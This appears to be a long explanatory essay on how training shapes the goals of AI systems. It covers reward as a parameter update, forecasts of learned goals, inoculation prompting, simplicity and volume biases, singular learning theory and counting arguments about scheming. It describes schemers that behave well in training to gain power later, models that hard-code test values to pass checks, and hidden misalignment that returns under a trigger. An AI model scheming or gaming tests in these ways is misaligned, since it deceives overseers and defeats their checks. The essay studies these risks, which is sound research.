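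In process-based supervision, developers reward sensible-looking steps instead of the final result. This weakens the reward for pursuing results by any available means, but on Mallen's graph it doesn't reduce the selection of schemers at all, since a schemer will take whatever steps the raters reward. Selecting on a network's internal computations might help more, because a network probably has less control over how they look than over its behavior.

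Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves some things out. Systems that reflect on their own goals may change them, and in the follow-up he says this might be the main cause of AI motives. Systems that share memories could also spread motives during deployment, through something like cultural evolution. Readers of the original post asked how the model applies to systems that keep learning after release, which blurs the line between training and deployment. And if training is strongly path-dependent, meaning that its results depend on the order of events, a graph of a single task will not capture how the motives formed. For example, an early penalty might stop a system from ever trying a kind of cheating that would have earned reward later.

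### Reward as an update to the network

Reward-seeking can seem the natural outcome of reinforcement learning, since textbooks describe the agent as maximising reward. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued against this in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them changes the parameters θ after an action by

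Δθ = α · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gave to action *a* in situation *s*, and the gradient ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in parameter space that makes that action more likely. *R* is the reward, and α sets the step size. The update uses the reward only as a multiplier, so it works even if the network doesn't represent the reward, let alone want it.

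Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that produced the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, nothing in its training has given it a reason to press the button itself. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about rubbish. Some people expect early thoughts about reward to grow into a desire for reward. Turner replies that if the bin stood in a blue room, they could equally expect early thoughts about blue walls to grow into a desire for blue walls.

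Turner has a separate answer to the claim that training selects agents for getting reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people organise their lives around that aim, so selecting for an effect does not guarantee a creature that pursues it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selection for getting reward is equally selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Some learning algorithms are proven to find the policy with the most reward, but the proofs require the agent to try everything often enough. Turner compares this requirement to a learning process that forces a person to travel across the world for cocaine they have never tried.

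De Font Reaulx's slides on what reward corresponds to in people separate the same two roles: supplying signals for learning, which requires something simple enough to be innate, and being what the agent tries to achieve.

Turner's argument shows that training a system on reward does not necessarily make it seek reward, but it does not show that reward-seeking is unlikely. He had expected agents to develop other goals before they could understand reward. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and may already produce reasoning about it that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner later withdrew that part of the argument for this reason, though he still expected that reward would not become the main goal. Another objection is that policy-gradient training can produce a network that itself searches for reward, so the simplicity of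 the update does not firmly limit what the network learns to do.

Turner and Mallen mostly agree about the reward. Both hold that it favours reward-seeking no more than it favours some other motives with the same effects. They differ in their priors, meaning how seriously they take reward-seeking as a candidate before considering what the reward favours.

### A forecast of the candidates

Kokotajlo (2025) wrote *AI Goals Forecast* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as background to a fictional scenario in which a company automates its own AI research in 2027. The scenario's AI system, Agent-3, learns mostly from automatically scored tasks, with some training on a written specification of how it should behave. Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated the probability that each type of goal would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several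 types can do so at once, so each forecaster's probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Type of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where the specification differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or whatever would score highly | 50% | 5% | 20% |
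| Proxies for reward, including generally useful things such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as a role learned from science fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

All three worked from the same description of the training, yet Kokotajlo's probability that reward would feature in the system's goals was ten times Larsen's. The argument for reward is that a system with any other goal will sometimes score lower by pursuing it, and training will then change the system until it puts reward first. The argument against is that such conflicts may be too rare to matter in a limited number of training steps, or may never arise if the scoring is accurate enough. The estimates are informed people's guesses about an imaginary system and aren't based on any set of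 training runs. They are most useful for showing how much people can disagree while accepting the same facts about the reward.

Kokotajlo also describes what could happen when training does punish a system for following its goal. Suppose that a system values honesty and loses reward for admitting failures. It might give up honesty as a goal. It might keep the goal but come to count misleading remarks as honest, or learn not to think about the question while it works. It might come to believe that its failures were successes. Or gradient descent might find no route to a higher-scoring arrangement and leave the goal as it was. Reward can rise in the same way in the first four cases. Someone who knows only that reward discouraged the admissions can therefore explain why they became rarer, but not which of these changes occurred in the system.

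### Whether selection explains an individual's traits

Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar gap. Elliott Sober held in 1984 that natural selection explains the make-up of a population but not the traits of any individual in it. He imagined a room open only to children who can read at a certain level. The entry rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why any particular child can. She could already read that well before she entered, so explaining her ability requires describing how she learned.

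Karen Neander replied that Sober had overlooked cumulative selection. Suppose a useful organ requires two mutations, each occurring once in a million births, and a population has a million births per generation. If the first mutation does not spread, about one newborn per generation carries it, and that newborn has a one-in-a-million chance of also getting the second. If the first mutation is useful enough to spread to everyone, a newborn with both will appear about once per generation. Selection therefore helps explain how the organ arose, as well as why it became common. Sober answered that this explains why some individual or other has the organ, but not why this individual has it. Part of the disagreement is about identity. If an animal could not have had different parents, a different history of selection would have produced different animals and could not have given this one different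 traits.

Gradient descent avoids that puzzle because it changes a single network that persists throughout training. It is more like the child's reading lessons than the rule at the door. The updates help cause the network's traits, and the same starting network could have turned out differently with other data. Neander's point about accumulation also applies, because the gradient in Turner's formula depends on the current parameters, so each update affects what the next one can strengthen.

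Reward selects among actions in a fairly literal sense, because reinforcement learning tries different actions and strengthens those that earn more reward. It selects among goals only by analogy. In evolution, variants compete, and their success explains which of them remain. Gradient descent has no population of networks, so no rival version with a different goal is tried and rejected. Explaining a network's goal therefore means saying how the updates strengthened the computations behind it.

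A company that trains several models and deploys the best one does select among them, much as in Sober's room. Kokotajlo similarly distinguishes local modification, such as gradient descent, from the company's less local process of trying different models and training methods. Suppose that 100 training runs produce 30 models with the intended goal, 60 that misbehave in tests and 10 schemers that pass. Rejecting the 60 raises the share of schemers from 10 per cent to 25 per cent without changing any network. The tests therefore explain why the deployed model behaves well in tests, but not where its goal came from.

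Another of Sober's distinctions is relevant to Turner's red object. In a toy with a series of sieves, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all the smallest balls are green. There is selection *for* small size, which makes the balls fall through, but only selection *of* green ones. In CoinRun, the coin produced the reward, but the agent touched the coin because it moved right, so moving right was a cause of the reward in that agent. If the agent had been seeking the coin, seeking it would have been the cause instead. Knowing that the coin produced the reward is therefore not enough to say whether training selected for seeking the coin; one also has to know which tendency the agent had.

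### Competence without a particular goal

Reward can support a firmer conclusion about what a capable system must know. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps has learned a predictive model of its environment. This world model estimates how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

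The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that every state can be reached from every other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another must not change over time. The agent always acts the same way given the same history and goal, and it has at least two available actions. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach the workshop, then repair the machine", or choices between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

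One can then recover the world model by offering the agent choices. Suppose that a door opens on 70 per cent of attempts. Ask the agent to try it 100 times and let it choose, by its first action, between two goals: that the door opens at most *k* times, or that it opens more than *k* times. For small *k* a competent agent chooses "more than *k*", and for large *k* it chooses "at most *k*". It switches near *k* = 70, which reveals the probability even to somebody who has never seen the door. Richens and colleagues show that an estimate *p̂* obtained in this way differs from the true probability *p* by a limited amount:

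|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *p* = 0.7, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The bound tightens as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. The bound is no use for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

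They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about the failure rate, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. For random agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half and gives less accurate estimates. Cifuentes also showed that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

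Under these assumptions, the theorem rules out any training method or network design that produces the competence without the knowledge. It does not determine the agent's own goal, because somebody else supplies the goal each time. An agent that wants the door open and one that wants it shut could use the same model of the door. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour and a world model. Richens and colleagues compare these familiar problems with their own, which is to infer a world model from behaviour and a goal. The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan, only that its choices contain the information.

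### The same behaviour under a different instruction

A system can learn different things from training that strengthens the same behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at Anthropic, showed this in *Inoculation Prompting* by keeping a set of bad examples and changing only the instructions that came with them. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, so there was no reward during training, but a careless reward might have favoured the same answers.

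In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a small language model, on Python problems that each came with one test. Every answer in the training set was a cheat that hard-coded the value needed to pass the test. In one version, the prompt contained only the problem, while in another it also included an instruction to cheat, such as saying the code should work only on the given test and fail on everything else. The researchers then gave the models new problems without that instruction and checked the code against the visible test and two hidden ones.

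Models told to cheat in training cheated less and produced more correct solutions than models trained on the same answers without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the original model, even though they had seen only cheating in training. When half of the training answers were correct, models trained with any of the four instructions did better than the original. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and use. The results were averages over five training runs.

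Mallen's model suggests an explanation. When the prompt asks for working code and the training favours cheating, a model that follows instructions does worse than one that cheats. When the prompt asks for cheating, following instructions fits every example, and training no longer discourages it. Wichers and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that training has less to change when the instruction already makes the model misbehave. They tested this by correlating how strongly each instruction produced the bad behaviour before training with how well it protected against that behaviour afterwards. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating in a different model, 0.57 for agreeing with users' wrong sums, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

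The hypothesis does not explain every result. None of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, yet some of them protected it well. Small changes in wording could also matter. In the experiment with sums, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". The answers in the training set were identical, so nobody could have predicted that difference from them.

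Later work found that the unwanted behaviour can persist while hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight GPT-4.1 models trained with different random seeds on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still misbehaved under some other instructions, including a harmless one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the original instruction as a learned trigger, so restoring or closely paraphrasing it can bring the behaviour back. Developers who know the training instructions can therefore identify some of the prompts they most need to test.

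## Which models training prefers when several fit equally well

Mallen's implicit priors determine which solution training favors when several fit equally well, but nobody can calculate these priors for a large network. For a model with only two weights, the calculation takes a few lines and shows where such a preference can come from.

### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a model steers a character in a game like CoinRun. A positive output moves the character right and a negative output moves it left. The model receives two cues, one from the coin with strength 1 and one from the wall with strength 2. Each cue is positive when its object is on the right and negative when it is on the left. The model multiplies the coin cue by a weight *a* and the wall cue by a weight *b*, then adds the results. In training, both objects are always on the right and the correct output is 1, so the model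 fits perfectly whenever

*a* + 2*b* = 1.

The weights (1, 0), which use only the coin, satisfy this. So do the weights (0, 0.5), which use only the wall, and infinitely many mixtures of the two.

Let *e* = *a* + 2*b* − 1 be the model's error. Gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, changes the weights as follows:

- *a* becomes *a* − 2η*e*
- *b* becomes *b* − 4η*e*

The wall's weight moves twice as far as the coin's at every step, because the wall cue is twice as strong. With η = 0.05, the coin and wall weights start at zero and go to (0.1, 0.2), (0.15, 0.3), then (0.175, 0.35), approaching (0.2, 0.4). The wall then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the output and the coin contributes 0.2. If somebody moves the coin to the left and leaves the wall on the right, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the character runs away from the coin.

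If training instead starts from (0.5, 0), the coin already supplies half of the required output. Training ends at (0.6, 0.2), so the coin contributes 0.6 and the wall 0.4. With the coin on the left, the output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the character goes to the coin. The two models have the same design and training data, and both fit that data without error.

Anyone who knows the starting weights can work out which cue will win by following the steps. This is a small mechanistic account, and it supports the strongest kind of claim, that a particular outcome will occur. Somebody who knows only how the starting weights were drawn can still give a probability. From any start (*a*₀, *b*₀), the coin's final weight is

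*a* = 0.2 + 0.8*a*₀ − 0.4*b*₀,

and the coin wins if this exceeds 0.5. Suppose that both starting weights come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The final weight then has a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and variance (0.64 + 0.16) × 0.25 = 0.2, which makes its standard deviation about 0.45. The threshold lies 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the coin wins in about 25 per cent of runs. This is a statistical account of the same process. Gradient descent involves no chance here, and the 25 per cent reflects only ignorance of the start.

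One can get the same figure without any training by drawing pairs of weights from the starting distribution, discarding every pair that does not fit the training data to within a tiny margin, and counting how often the coin wins among the rest. This is Bayesian conditioning, with the starting distribution as the prior and the distribution of the remaining pairs as the posterior. It agrees with gradient descent here because gradient descent moves the weights only in the direction (1, 2), so the component at right angles to that direction does not change. Conditioning leaves the distribution of that component unchanged too, because the two components are independent when both weights have the same normal distribution.

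The agreement is fragile. If the coin's starting weight has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the coin wins in about 36 per cent of training runs but in 50 per cent of the surviving random draws. In a deep network, the effect of changing one weight also depends on the other weights, so the direction of movement keeps changing and training is not guaranteed to match conditioning. Researchers have still looked for an approximate match, because it would let them ask how common a solution is among random parameter settings without considering how training reaches it.

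### Trained networks and random draws

The most direct comparison comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd from 10,000 images in the MNIST dataset. The researchers trained the network a million times from random starting parameters. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded how it labelled 100 other images. They counted how often each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of labels appeared.

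Mingard and colleagues also estimated how often each labelling would appear if one drew parameters at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training images. Random drawing would almost never produce a network that fits 10,000 images, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives the answer for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both training and simulated random drawing, and each labelling's frequencies under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the new images on average, and the simulated random draws mislabelled 1.61 per cent. They found similar agreement for other network designs, several variants of SGD, and data on clothing, film reviews and the ionosphere.

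If every possible labelling were equally likely, a network that fitted the training images would do no better than chance on new ones, because more than half of the labellings get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong. Real networks do much better because random parameters express some functions far more often than others. Mingard and colleagues argue informally that gradient descent should follow the same pattern. If one solution occupies a vastly larger region of parameter space than another, training will probably reach it from far more starting points. They compare this with the evolution of RNA molecules, which reaches roughly the structures that random sequences produce most often.

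This reasoning depends on differences in volume outweighing everything else that affects training. When the researchers gave random labels to 20 per cent of the training images, those differences shrank and trained networks matched the random draws much less closely. The trained networks mislabelled 13.4 per cent of a set of 50 new images, against 5.8 per cent for the random draws. The labellings that both methods found made up 99.3 per cent of the probability for random draws but only 24.3 per cent for trained networks. The details of training also mattered in the experiments without random labels. With one variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent.

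These experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when cues conflict, because the new images came from the same collection as the training images. In the two-cue model, every pair of weights that fits the training examples gives the correct output whenever the coin and the wall are on the same side. Comparing trained models with randomly drawn ones on such examples would show perfect agreement, even when the coin outweighs the wall in 36 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other. To find out whether the match extends to learned goals, researchers would have to compare the two groups on examples where the goals call for different outputs.

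### Simplicity in random networks and in early training

The labellings that Mingard and colleagues found most often were also simple, meaning that few images lay close to another image with a different label. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a network or a training method to produce simple functions when complicated ones would fit just as well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this bias in networks with random parameters in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. The probability that such a network computes a given function can fall roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rises, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). If the probability halved with each extra bit in a function's shortest description, a function that needed 20 more bits would be about a million times less likely. The strength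 of the bias varies between networks. It weakened when Mingard, Rees and colleagues moved their networks towards a chaotic regime, and the networks then did worse on new examples.

Simplicity can also come from the order in which a network learns. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks during training with linear classifiers, which only add up weighted inputs. One task was to separate photographs of five kinds of object from those of five other kinds. When the network first performed as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier accounted for 80 per cent of the information the network's answers gave about the correct labels. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have accounted for 31 per cent. The network later learned more complicated distinctions but kept what it had in common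 with the linear classifier, even after it fitted every training example.

If a simple cue works for most of the training data, a network may learn to use it first and keep using it after learning something more accurate, which is a reason to take simple proxies seriously. "Simple" here means easy for a particular network to compute from a particular input, which isn't always the same as short to say in English. "Go to the coin" and "go right" are about equally short, but their length doesn't indicate how hard it is for a network to detect a coin in the pixels.

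### Guess and check

A Gaussian process only approximates a real network, so some researchers have drawn the parameters of real networks at random. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used "guess and check", generating random parameters until a network classified every training example correctly. This method uses no gradients, so its only bias is towards solutions that take up a lot of parameter space (conference slides of the same title, 2023). With small training sets, the networks it found were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with SGD.

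Chiang and colleagues took this as support for the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data occupy much more space than those that do badly. The slides include an example of a bad solution, a network that the researchers deliberately trained to fit 11 training examples but fail on five test examples. On the volume hypothesis, ordinary training rarely ends at such solutions because there are relatively few of them. Each good solution can occupy a small region as long as there are many such regions, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*.

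Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and got a different result. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues set the starting parameters and scaled the loss. In their experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks, because extra width helped only gradient descent. They used at most 32 training examples with two possible labels, since guess and check needs too many guesses on larger training sets.

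Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict. Yang and colleagues had used much larger training sets and found that typical solutions were often as good as those from carefully tuned SGD. To cover the range in between, Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Their program moved through the possible networks by changing a few weights at a time, rather than guessing at random until a network fit. Each time it reached a given combination of training and test accuracy, it added a penalty that made it less likely to return to that combination. Once it was visiting all the combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties showed how many networks had each one. Some of these runs took more than three weeks.

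The results below are for the basic network, which sorted images into ten categories. The random-draw figure is the most common test accuracy among the networks that fitted every training image.

| Images | Number in training | Random draws | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
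| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

With 30 images, gradient descent finds networks that are far better than the typical network that fits those images. With more images, the typical network improves and the gap shrinks but does not disappear. The trend had exceptions, such as a deeper network on the digits, for which the gap grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, and Pakman and colleagues do not present them as models of large-scale training.

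In some kinds of network, guess and check (drawing random networks until one fits the data) cannot match gradient descent. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that use a few measurements to reconstruct a table of numbers built from a small number of underlying patterns. They proved that as such a network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than choosing one random network and ignoring the measurements. For a simpler version of the network, they proved that guess and check approaches perfect reconstruction as depth increases. Gradient descent does well in both cases, so good performance in wide networks must come partly from gradient descent and not only from how common good solutions are.

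Pakman and colleagues raise another problem with using the volume hypothesis as a basic explanation. Whether a solution does well on new data depends on which new data one chooses, so the training set alone does not determine which solutions are good. They prefer to start from simplicity bias and treat volume as one of its consequences. The same problem applies to learned goals. On ordinary CoinRun levels, agents that seek the coin and agents that go right both count as good solutions, so even a proof that good solutions occupy nearly all of the volume would not show which of the two is more common.

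### The volume around a trained network

If volume matters, it would help to measure it for a particular network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start at a network's trained parameters and find how far they can move in a random direction before the network's outputs change by more than a small tolerance. They repeat this in many directions and calculate a volume from the distances, weighting each parameter setting by how likely the starting distribution is to produce it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random draw from that distribution would land in this region about once in 10^360,000,000 attempts.

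Training does not choose weights at random, so the figure is not the probability that training will produce such a model. The figure is also very uncertain, because most random directions miss the few in which the region extends furthest. The simplest version of the method can give an estimate millions of orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly, but they say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are.

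They use the estimates mainly for comparisons. In one, they trained one image network normally and another to fit the training data but do badly on a set of held-out images. The second network ended with a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had the larger volume for much of training. It fell below the first only after about 30,000 steps, around when its performance on the held-out images got much worse. Volume fell during training in both networks and in Pythia, which fits the idea that a network becomes more complex as it learns.

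To get from volumes to the chance that training ends in one region rather than another, one also needs to know how strongly training concentrates on each region. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two. For regions *A* and *B* that both have low training loss,

P(*A*) ÷ P(*B*) = (volume of *A* ÷ volume of *B*) × (density in *A* ÷ density in *B*).

Density is how much more often training ends at a typical point in a region than a random draw from the starting distribution would land there. Suppose coin-seeking agents occupy 1,000 times as much volume as agents that go right, but the density is 10,000 times as high for agents that go right. Training is then ten times as likely to produce an agent that goes right as a coin-seeking one. In the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, density depends only on training loss, so if two regions fit equally well, their relative likelihood depends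 only on their volumes. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that differences in density usually matter less than differences in volume, or that training chooses between separate regions in proportion to their volume, though not between parts of the same region.

A bowl-shaped loss that curves more sharply in some directions than in others shows why training can depart from Bayesian sampling even within one region. Gradient descent alone shrinks the spread of the parameters exponentially faster in the sharply curved directions. For example, if the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, then after one unit of training time the spread in the first direction is about 8,000 times smaller than in the second. In a Bayesian posterior it would be only about three times smaller. Adding random noise of equal strength in every direction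 would eventually produce the Bayesian result. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that SGD would sample from the posterior if the noise from its random batches had the same strength in all directions and did not change during training. In practice the noise is stronger in the steep directions. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed that SGD with a constant, suitably chosen step size can approximate a posterior near one optimum. This is useful for statistics, but it does not establish which of many distant solutions training will reach.

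### Weighing accuracy against simplicity

The competing solutions discussed so far fit the training data equally well, but real solutions often differ slightly in fit, for example because a few training levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how Bayesian inference weighs this difference in fit against complexity.

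After *n* training examples, Bayesian inference gives each parameter setting a weight equal to its prior density times e^(−*nL*), where *L* is the setting's average loss. The weight of a whole region is the sum over all its settings. If the lowest loss in the region is *L*, settings whose loss exceeds it by much more than 1/*n* add very little, so the sum depends on the volume of settings within about 1/*n* of the best. The volume of settings within a small margin *c* of the best usually shrinks in proportion to *c*^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Putting *c* = 1/*n* gives a volume proportional to *n*^(−λ), so

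weight of the region ≈ e^(−*nL*) × *n*^(−λ).

Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a cost, and the region with the lowest cost has the most weight:

cost ≈ *n* × *L* + λ × log *n*.

The coefficient measures complexity because it is lower when more nearby settings do almost as well. For a single weight *w* with loss *w*², the settings with loss within *c* of the minimum have *w* between −√*c* and √*c*, so λ is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, it is flatter near the minimum and λ is only ¼. In the two-cue model, the good settings form a strip of width proportional to √*c* around the line *a* + 2*b* = 1, so λ is ½, as if the model had one weight instead of two.

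Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula to compare a simple but unintended solution with a complex solution that does what the developers meant. Suppose that the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its coefficient is higher by 10. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is

10 × log *n* − 0.01 × *n*,

which is positive as long as *n* ÷ log *n* is below 1,000, or until *n* is about 9,100. With 1,000 examples the value is about +59, an overwhelming preference for the simple solution. With 20,000 it is about −101, an equally decisive preference for the complex one. Better accuracy eventually wins because its advantage grows in proportion to *n*, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

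The calculation adds a kind of inductive bias to Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument about levels that separate a proxy from the intended goal. If such levels are a tenth as common, so that the difference in loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the crossover moves from about 9,100 examples to about 117,000. If no training example separates the goals, the difference in loss is zero and more data strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. If the coefficients differ by 10, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 multiplies the odds in favour of the simpler solution by 10¹⁰. On this account, collecting more of the original CoinRun levels could make developers more certain to get the simpler of the two goals, whichever that was.

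The formula cannot always rank solutions by complexity. In the two-cue model, λ is ½ everywhere on the line of solutions, so neither the coin nor the wall is simpler by this measure. The coin's 25 per cent chance comes from where the line passes through the starting distribution, and the formula omits this because its effect does not grow with *n*. Omitted terms can also move a crossover, by roughly 560 training examples if they differed by 5 between the two solutions in the larger example.

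This describes Bayesian inference with a large number of examples, not gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters that the posterior favours. They hypothesize that training at a given step favours solutions similar to those favoured by a posterior for some number of examples, and that this number grows as training continues. If so, training should first approach simple solutions and later move to more complex ones that fit better.

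Their main evidence is a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The networks learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. As the hypothesis predicts, they first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then settled on one that memorised the training problems and had a higher coefficient. This supports the hypothesis for one kind of task, where researchers already knew both solutions and could measure them. It does not show that the odds from the formula match the share of training runs that end at each solution. The simpler solution in this study was also the one that worked on new problems, but whether a preference for simplicity helps or harms developers depends on the alternatives.

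### Laws for aggregate quantities

Other theorists study the training process directly and try to predict its overall behaviour. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging and propose calling it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. They point out that neural networks are unusually easy to study, because researchers know the rule that updates the parameters and can record every weight and gradient. The difficulty lies in the complexity of the process.

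Simon and colleagues cite five lines of work. Some simplified networks, like the two-cue model, have exact solutions. Others become easier to analyse as their width or depth goes to infinity. Simple empirical laws describe quantities such as the loss on new data and the sharpness of the loss around a solution. These include scaling laws, which relate performance to network size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Researchers have also learned to separate the effects of settings such as the step size, so they can tune a small network and use the settings on a large one. Some patterns, including certain inductive biases, recur across networks and tasks.

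The theory mostly concerns averages and totals, and Simon and colleagues want its limits to be explicit. They compare it with statistical mechanics, which can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They expect it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts of a trained network compute and which they compare to biology. They also aim to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. But a law for the loss curve cannot by itself identify a learned goal, because runs that end with different goals can have the same curve.

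The two-cue model has such a pair of runs. One run starts at (0, 0) and the other at (0.5, −0.25). Both begin with an output of 0, and with η = 0.05 their error halves at every step, so the squared error goes from 1 to 0.25 to 0.0625 in both. The first run ends at (0.2, 0.4) and follows the wall when the cues conflict. The second ends at (0.7, 0.15), where the coin contributes 0.7 and the wall 0.3, so it follows the coin.

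## Arguments from the number of possible goals

Knowing the distribution of the starting weights in the two-cue model is enough to calculate how often the coin wins, but nobody can do this for the goals of a large language model. Some researchers instead argue from the number of possible goals. If far more goals of one kind than another fit the training, they expect training to produce a goal of the more numerous kind. These counting arguments matter most in the debate over scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later.

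### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

The fullest statement comes from Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. Four kinds of model would score highly. One wants the coins, one wants something that nearly always comes with the coins, one wants the reward itself, and one is a schemer. The strict counting argument then runs:

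1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly.
2. A schemer can score highly with a very wide range of goals. It might want as many paperclips as possible over all time, or staples, or happiness.
3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of the other kinds.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Premise 2 holds only if scheming would serve those goals. Scheming would not serve a goal of making paperclips, for example, if training changes that goal anyway or if the model never gets a chance at power. Carlsmith has doubts about whether scheming would preserve the goal and whether the model would get that chance. The model must also recognize that it is in training and have goals that concern what happens after the episode ends.

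Carlsmith does not accept the step from 3 to 4, because it treats every individual model as equally likely. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob is equally likely to choose any restaurant, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91 per cent. But Bob may choose a cuisine first, and if he prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Training might likewise favour one class of model over another, however many models each class contains.

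Training could easily overcome even an enormous majority of schemer-like goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals that remain possible. A hundred steps would cancel the schemers' advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. But he made up the ratio, and the steps cancel the advantage only if they remove schemers and leave the other models. If both kinds earn exactly the same reward, the reward does not favor removing schemers over the others.

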